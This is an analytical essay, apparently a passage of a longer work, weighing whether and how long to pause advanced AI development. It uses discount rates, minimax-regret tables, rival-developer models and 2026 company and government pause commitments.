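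Discounting can also turn a delay into a nearly permanent halt. If the risk starts at 80 percent, falls by 0.1 percent a year and life afterwards is no better than now, the best delay at a 3 percent discount rate is 612 years, so nobody now alive would see the launch. If the risk is 50 percent and never falls, raising the discount rate from zero to 3 percent changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

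The discount rate matters most when people are unlikely to die waiting. Bostrom considers a case where ordinary medicine, or AI short of the dangerous kind, cuts death rates to the level he expects after a successful launch. In one example, the system already exists, carries an 80 percent risk and would make life twice as good. The lower death rates lengthen the best pause from 6 years to 18 at a discount rate of 3 percent, and to 34 years at 1.5 percent. If near-human AI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause at 3 percent would last less than three years.

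The prospect of better medicine can justify a longer pause. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that researchers will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They might then postpone the launch of advanced AI for 50 years and face a smaller risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years. A pause that funds research on ageing could therefore strengthen the case for extending it.

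### Discounting and minimax regret

A high enough discount rate also reverses the minimax regret choice between building now and never building. Discounting at 3 percent reduces the regret of never building a safe AI from 1,360 life-years to 14.4, but reduces the regret of building a lethal one only from 40 to 18.2, so never building has the smaller maximum regret.

The two regrets are equal when the discount rate d is m0 − 2 × m1, or about 2.4 percent a year. With the rising death rate, minimax regret favors never building when d is above about 1.8 percent. Economists often use discount rates in this range, so two people who agree on every fact and both follow minimax regret could reach opposite conclusions because one is slightly more impatient.

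If life after success is twice as good, building advanced AI is the better choice at every discount rate. With a discount rate of d and death rates of m0 now and m1 after success, an ordinary life is worth 1/(m0 + d) and a life after success is worth 2/(m1 + d). The second is always more than twice the first because m1 is smaller than m0, so the gain from success exceeds the loss from failure. If wealth makes life 7/6 as good, building is the better choice only at discount rates below about 3.3 percent.

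Adding a ten-year pause back to the menu makes the result less sensitive. At a discount rate of 3 percent and with no change in the quality of life, the regrets are:

| Regret at a 3 percent discount rate (discounted life-years per person) | Safe now | Safe after ten years' work | Never safe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 26.5 | 18.2 | 26.5 |
| Ten-year pause, then build | 6.1 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
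| Never build | 14.4 | 8.3 | 0 | 14.4 |

The pause ranks first, as it does without discounting. Never building advanced AI ranks second instead of last, and it overtakes the pause only at discount rates just above 5 percent. A reliable safety test would reduce the pause's largest regret from 10.5 to 6.1.

### A person's own impatience

Whether people should discount years of life at all may depend on whether the years are their own or someone else's. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to discount even one's own. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a reasonable person gives later parts of their life as much weight as earlier parts, except where they are less certain. Someone who gives up two good years in old age for one good year now will be worse off over their life as a whole, and will probably wish later that they had chosen differently.

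In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit defended caring less about one's distant future. He thought that what matters in survival is the psychological connection between a person now and the same person later, through memories, intentions and character. These connections weaken over time, so it can be rational to care less about a later self who has few of them. The argument is more plausible for a 1,400-year life than for an ordinary one, because a person of 900 might remember almost nothing of their first century and have none of the ambitions they had then.

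On Parfit's view, weak psychological connections to our future selves are a reason to discount distant centuries, but they give almost no reason to prefer a launch in 2027 to one in 2037. People's characters don't usually change so much in ten years that they stop caring what happens to them. A successful launch is therefore worth less than the full 1,400 years, while a few years' delay is hardly any worse, which favours waiting.

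A different defence is that people's lives are their own, and a government that decides for them should respect how they value their years, though it is hard to find out what they want. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Barnett cites research on time discounting and personal finance as evidence that most people care little about humanity's distant future. But if people are that impatient, they also care little about most of the 1,400 years that make speed attractive. Barnett can still appeal to their wish to be healthier and richer soon, but the case for speed then rests much more on improving people's lives than on extending them.

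Some impatience is also too erratic to respect. Bostrom calculates that the swimmer who balks at cold water would need a discount rate of about 50 percent a minute to justify staying out, and nobody applies such a rate to anything else. Psychologists and economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the next few moments very steeply and later periods much less. It makes people reverse their plans, as in the repeated postponements that Bostrom fears. Bostrom's formulas use constant discount rates, which don't produce such reversals, so they describe a more consistent impatience than most people have.

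Any single discount rate will be wrong for many people. Häggström's complaint that Bostrom's calculation leaves out people's actual preferences also applies to the choice of rate. A rate of zero is too low for people who care most about the next few decades, and 3 percent is too high for those who would gladly wait for a long life. Asking people directly would help, although few have had any practice in valuing life a thousand years from now.

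### Discounting other people's lives

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a death ten years from now counts for about a quarter less than the same death today, even though the victim loses just as much. The economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), and most moral philosophers who have written about it agree, at least when it comes to other people's lives.

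Even a low discount rate has extreme results over long periods. *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post that traces this objection to Cowen and Parfit, applies a rate of 1 percent a year to a million people who live 1,500 years from now. Their combined welfare then counts for less than a third of one person's today.

For AI, the objection applies most directly to the extra d × p that favours waiting. If a launch kills everyone in 2036 instead of 2026, the victims live ten more years, which the model already includes. Discounting adds a further benefit to waiting because the deaths come later. It is easy to understand why a person would rather put off a risk to their own life, but much harder to justify a government treating the killing of everyone as less bad because it happens under a later administration.

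Economists have other reasons to discount, but most of them concern money. A dollar today can earn interest, and people who are richer in the future will gain less from an extra dollar. Neither is a reason to count a year of life in 2036 as worth less than one today. Both matter when comparing a pause with other ways to save lives, since money a government doesn't spend now could pay for more treatments later.

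Another reason to discount later benefits is that nobody may be alive to receive them. *Extinction risk and longtermism* describes how the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, discounted the future by 0.1 percent a year for this reason. That rate is an estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, so even someone with no time preference should accept it if the estimate is right. If the chance stays the same after AI arrives, it has the same effect in Bostrom's formulas as a discount rate. At 0.1 percent, it lowers the break-even risk for building AI now or never from 97 to 93 percent and lengthens the 8-month delay by about a month. If a successful AI would remove the danger of extinction, that danger is another reason to build AI sooner.

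The economist Kenneth Arrow, considering how much the present generation should save for later ones, defended some discounting by arguing that people may care more about themselves and those close to them than about distant strangers. That argument gives little reason to discount the lives of patients who would die during a ten-year pause, since they are alive now and include people's own parents.

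A government could also discount because its citizens do, and here it is easiest to confuse respecting people's impatience with discounting other people's lives. If everyone now alive discounts their own future at 3 percent, adding up their lives as they value them gives the same total as discounting all later years at 3 percent. The two methods give different totals for people not yet born. Someone born in 2500 may be impatient about the years after 2500, but that is no reason to count their whole life for less because it starts late.

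In the earlier example, the population lasts a million years after a successful launch, which gives 1,000,000 life-years per person now alive. Discounting everything from today at 3 percent a year reduces the value of that future to about 33 life-years per person. If a government instead discounts each future person's years only from that person's birth, and people live 1,400 years on average, the future is still worth roughly 23,000. Discounting for people's impatience about their own lives therefore leaves the impersonal case for safety largely intact, but also discounting later births at 3 percent a year nearly eliminates it.

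## What a pause forgoes when a rival keeps building

The tables so far assume that when one developer or country pauses, nobody else builds the AI. A rival that kept building would supply the cures and create the danger during the pause, so pausing would forgo fewer benefits and prevent less harm.

### A rival one year behind

Suppose the leader could launch advanced AI now, and a rival could launch an equally capable system a year later. Whether each system is safe depends on the same facts, and if the rival succeeds, its cures reach everyone. Now suppose the leader pauses. If AI is already safe, the average person can expect 1,366 more years of life, instead of 1,400 without the pause. If making AI safe takes ten years of work, the rival launches before that work is done, and everyone dies after a year.

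| Regret with a rival one year behind (life-years per person) | Safe now | Safe after ten years' work | Never safe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause for ten years, or never build | 34 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

The regret of an unnecessary pause falls from 301 to 34, because people wait one year for the cures instead of ten. The regret of building now falls from 1,099 to 1. In the base example, building now prevented a future in which ten years of research made AI safe. When a rival keeps building, the leader cannot reach that future whatever it chooses, so building now has the smaller maximum regret.

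Expected value gives the same answer unless the risk of catastrophe is above 97 percent. The break-even risk is the same as in the choice between building now and never building, because pausing only postpones the gamble, and postponing it is worthwhile only if the gamble is not worth taking.

But the leader's choice matters very little here. The 34 life-years are about 2 percent of the value of success, and they fall to about 10 with the rising death rate. If the rival were only three months behind, an unnecessary pause would forgo about 8 life-years even at Bostrom's higher death rate.

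The one-year figure matches an estimate in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The forecasters put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but they think China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Much of China's progress comes from using algorithms discovered in the United States and training on the outputs of American models, and China would have nothing new to copy during a pause.

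The rival would need a year to match the leader's current system. If the leader paused before anyone could build a dangerous AI, the rival would have to catch up and then do the rest of the work alone. If that took four years in total, the regret would be 129 for pausing and 4 for building.

### Cures that do not spread

If the rival doesn't share its cures, the pausing country's people must wait for their own. Their regret from an unnecessary ten-year pause goes back up to 301, and the pause doesn't protect them from a lethal launch by the rival.

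A rival is unlikely to keep its cures completely secret, since it could earn a great deal by selling a cure for cancer, and a country that stops developing AI can still import medicines. A delay is more plausible, and if the cures arrived five years after the rival's launch, the regret would be 189.

### A more or less careful rival

Two developers may also differ in how safe they make their systems. A pause that lets the rival build first leads to disaster if only the leader's AI would be safe, but avoids one if only the rival's would be.

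| Regret when safety can differ (life-years per person) | Both safe | Only the leader's safe | Only the rival's safe | Neither safe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0 | 1,366 | 1 | 1,366 |
| Let the rival go first | 34 | 1,399 | 0 | 0 | 1,399 |

Building now is still the better choice under minimax regret, but only by the value of the year's head start. Expected value is more informative here because it depends on which developer is more likely to fail. If the leader's risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, letting the rival go first has the higher expected value when the rival's risk is below about 18 percent. However, every developer has a motive to think it is more careful than its rivals.

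The second column also assumes that a safe AI would stop the rival from launching a lethal one. If it couldn't, everyone would die a year later whatever the leader did, and the 1,399 would fall to almost nothing. Letting the rival go first would then be a much better choice, with a largest regret of 34. The argument that "we must get there before someone reckless does" therefore holds only if getting there first gives the winner the power to stop the others and the winner is willing to use it.

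### Spending the lead on safety

A leader can also pause for exactly as long as its lead lasts. If a year of research would make the leader's AI safe but the rival's would still be lethal, building now forgoes 1,366 life-years. In that case, a ten-year pause forgoes almost as much because the rival launches first, while a one-year pause forgoes nothing. The largest regret from a one-year pause is the 34 life-years lost if AI was safe all along.

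A pause this short is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. With a 30 percent risk, a one-year pause needs to cut the risk by 1.7 percentage points, or by about half a point with the rising death rate. A ten-year pause without a rival had to cut the same risk by 19 points, or 6 with the rising rate.

Whether a year of research would make AI safe enough is much less certain. In the earlier paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers limiting the danger to roughly 1 percent a month. Without any safety research, the most capable model in the scenario would pose 57 times that danger. A company that devoted all its computing power to safety would need about 17 months to bring the danger under the limit. It has at most 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus a one-year lead. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as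 Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline.

A lead is also worth less if rivals can steal the systems behind it. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so racing ahead could give China the most capable systems soon after they are built. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

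### Losing power to the rival

A count of life-years leaves out the harm of living under a rival's control, which many governments fear most. In an essay on the competition with China, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for everyone else.

If a year of life under the rival's dominance is worth half as much as a year after the leader's success, the regret of an unnecessary pause rises from 34 to 716. The regret of building now stays at 1, because if the AI is lethal, nobody survives to live under either side. Even a small loss of value makes a government much less willing to let a safer rival go first. If life under the rival is worth 10 percent less and the leader's own risk is 20 percent, the rival's risk must be below about 9 percent for waiting to be better, compared with 18 percent if life under the rival is worth just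 as much.

A valuation like this can justify accepting a very high risk of extinction to avoid coming second, but it assumes that whoever launches first gains lasting control. It also assumes that citizens share their government's view of how bad the rival's dominance would be. Patients who need a cure, for example, may not care much which country develops it.

### A mutual pause

Critics of a pause usually attack a unilateral one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* objects that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks mainly for an international treaty that China would also have to sign.

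If both sides stop for ten years, researchers get the time they need, and the large regret of building returns.

| Regret with a mutual pause available (life-years per person) | Safe now | Safe after ten years' work | Never safe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 1,099 | 9 | 1,099 |
| Pause alone | 34 | 1,098 | 8 | 1,098 |
| Mutual ten-year pause | 301 | 0 | 0 | 301 |

The mutual pause wins easily. (Adding it also moves pausing alone just ahead of building now, a case of menu dependence.)

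A government cannot choose the last row alone, but it can offer to pause if the rival does, then build if the rival refuses. If the rival accepts, the largest regret is 301, from a mutual pause that proves unnecessary. If the rival refuses after three months of talks, the delay has forgone about 8 life-years. Building without making the offer risks a regret of 1,099 if the rival would have agreed. A serious offer is therefore the best choice under minimax regret, even for a government that expects a refusal, provided it thinks agreement is possible.

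If both developers are equally risky, a rival cheating on a pause makes little difference in life-years. Suppose AI needs ten years' work to be safe, both sides agree to wait, and the rival secretly builds and launches a lethal system after a year. Everyone dies, but they would have died a year earlier if the leader had built now instead of pausing. If AI was safe all along, the rival's cheating brings the cures sooner than the pause would have. The objection that a rival might cheat therefore depends on the loss of power or on the rival being more careless.

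### States of the world and responses to a choice

A regret table requires states that the chooser doesn't control. Whether AI is already safe is such a state, but a rival's conduct may not be, because the rival may pause only if the leader does.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a game between two countries to show how much a rival's choice matters. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration, combine survival, strategic control and the expense of development.

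If the states are "the rival pauses" and "the rival builds", building has no regret in either, because it yields 0.7 more than pausing in the first and 0.4 more in the second. A government that used this table would build even if it knew that the rival would copy its choice, and it would end up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get by pausing.

It is a mistake to compare two options within a column as though the rival would act the same way after either. Defining the states by how the rival would respond to each option avoids this.

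| Regret in Gan's game | Rival pauses regardless | Rival builds regardless | Rival copies the leader | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pause | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |

With the third column added, pausing has the smaller maximum regret. If the rival's only options are to copy or to build regardless, pausing also has the higher expected value when the chance of copying is above 21 percent.

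A hawk could add a fourth column for a rival that would exploit a pause but back down from a race. Pausing would have a regret of 2.6 in that column, and building would again be the better choice. The result therefore depends on which responses are credible, which can't be determined from the payoffs.

A rival can copy a pause only if it can see it. If each country decides in secret, neither decision can influence the other, and the table without the copying column is correct. Inspections therefore not only catch cheats but also let each side's restraint influence the other's.

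### How long each kind of pause lasts in Gan's model

Gan takes the scenario used earlier to estimate lost services and adds a follower, a country six months behind the leader. Gan again assumes that the leader needs 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent risk of losing control of AI. Available computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Let a be the speed of its own research, G the gap at the moment the leader stops, and δ the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. If the follower's own speed is constant, it catches up after

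(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Copying gets slower as less remains to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. For a six-month lead to become a twelve-month catch-up time, about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from copying. If the lead is really eight months, the share is 58 percent, and if it is four months, 94 percent. Nobody has measured this share directly.

The leader can therefore pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The table gives Gan's probabilities of catastrophe for pauses that include safety research. The last column applies Bostrom's life expectancies to these probabilities. In that calculation, loss of control counts as death, and only the time spent pausing counts as delay.

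| Pause | Probability of catastrophe | Expected life-years per person |
|---|---|---|
| None, both race | 80% | 280 |
| Leader alone, 12 months | 29% | 970 |
| Mutual, 12 months | 27% | 998 |
| Mutual, 24 months | 6.7% | 1,244 |
| Mutual, 36 months | 2.3% | 1,272 |
| Mutual, 48 months | 1.5% | 1,252 |

A mutual pause is hardly safer than a unilateral one of the same length, but it can last longer. By the fourth year, more people die waiting than the extra safety saves, although with the rising death rate the third and fourth years come out almost equal.

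These probabilities all assume that the first country to finish removes the danger posed by the other's AI. If the follower instead completes its own development, with safety research half as productive as the leader's, the risk is 94 percent after the leader's 12-month pause and 79 percent after a 24-month mutual pause. If the leader shares its safety research and the follower adopts half of that progress, the risk after the 12-month pause falls from 94 percent to 47 percent.

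A mutual pause can also stop being worth keeping, because computing power keeps growing and a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. If the leader stayed paused, a follower that cheated could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, in 8.6 months a year later, and in 5.7 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, both countries must spend more on monitoring, until its cost equals what they gain from the agreement. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out any agreement from the start.

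The limit also depends on how similar the countries are. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to work at the original price of monitoring. If both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because the countries gain more from keeping a safer agreement.

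The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs that value strategic control at four times survival, and Gan writes that no evidence guides these two values, so it should not be read as a forecast. The payoffs also use much lower risks than the rest of the scenario. With the scenario's own risks, an agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, restarting would be so dangerous that neither side would believe the other's threat to do it. Monitoring just good enough to deter cheating would still miss a secret programme about two times in three.

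A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader never responds. The follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. Cheating would be decisive only if the temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a war.

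The model also casts doubt on slowing down late, which both Bostrom and the AI Futures Project favour. A monthly limit on risk slows development mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous. Without a rival, this limit lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent. But if a rival is racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the rival catches up while both have highly capable systems. Holding capability research to a small, fixed share of computing power throughout and giving a quarter to safety lowers the global risk to 41 percent.

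### How each kind of pause can backfire

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause, which differ mainly in what rivals do. In one, the front-runner uses its lead to pause while rivals keep building. Bostrom thinks this kind has the fewest side effects because it needs no regulator or enforcement. But a competitor may catch up too soon for the pause to help. He writes that it is unclear who is ahead at present, and that any lead amounts to a few months. If the case for more precautions is strong, the competitor that catches up might agree to stop too.

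A government moratorium stops domestic competitors but not foreign ones. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. That makes one case in the table of differing risks more likely, the one where only the leader's AI would have been safe. If the moratorium exempts national security, development moves into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it and a small group could use it to seize power. Badly written rules might create paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the danger.

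An international ban can avoid the military exemption, but parties may cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and both the cheating and the accusations could start a conflict. Loose enforcement would leave AI development to the states least willing to cooperate, while tight enforcement would need a powerful control apparatus, which Bostrom fears could become totalitarian.

Any long pause can also create what Bostrom calls an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody is allowed to train larger models, progress could be explosive once the pause ends. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about agreements that collapse, and its proposal for a deal with China includes a way for each side to destroy the other's computing power.

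Bostrom suggests a more modest option. If American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced when dangerous systems are close, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. This avoids a permanent ban, but the inspections would have to be ready in advance.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic unilaterally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and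 careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change, saying that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

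This argument uses the same reasoning as the first table in this section but adds a careless rival. It is sound if competitors would build regardless, but a public promise is also meant to influence them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any AI company worthless. The critics ask why anyone else should make the promise if Anthropic can't.

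Anthropic's own account gives the critics some support. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, so competitors did copy it when doing so required little sacrifice. That is weak evidence that they would copy a much more demanding pause. But a company that drops a promise before the feared situation arises makes its later promises harder to believe, and a conditional offer works only if the other side believes it.

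The February policy contains two conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. This resembles Bostrom's front-runner, which uses its lead to delay. If all competitors at that level can argue strongly that their own risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies have similar capabilities and some are careless.

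OpenAI has also moved towards mutual restraint. In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits. He suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

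Altman and Brockman's proposal followed a week later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would require companies to have safeguards before each step up in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Such limits forgo nothing until a company reaches one. After that, they work like a mutual pause of unknown length, which ends when the safeguards are good enough.

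OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* holds that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not any single lab, company or interest group. But those processes have no authority beyond national borders, so an American decision to pause would still leave China free to continue.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP, which describes their letter, recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification methods. The United States announced that dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.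 Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreeing on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account AI should stay "always under human control".

Neither statement commits anyone to a pause or gives the other side anything to inspect. Verification also takes the longest to prepare. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a domestic pause almost at once, but that an international pause agreed without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips. That would also take existing services away from patients and customers, so the benefits forgone in a mutual pause depend partly on whether the inspectors are ready before it starts.
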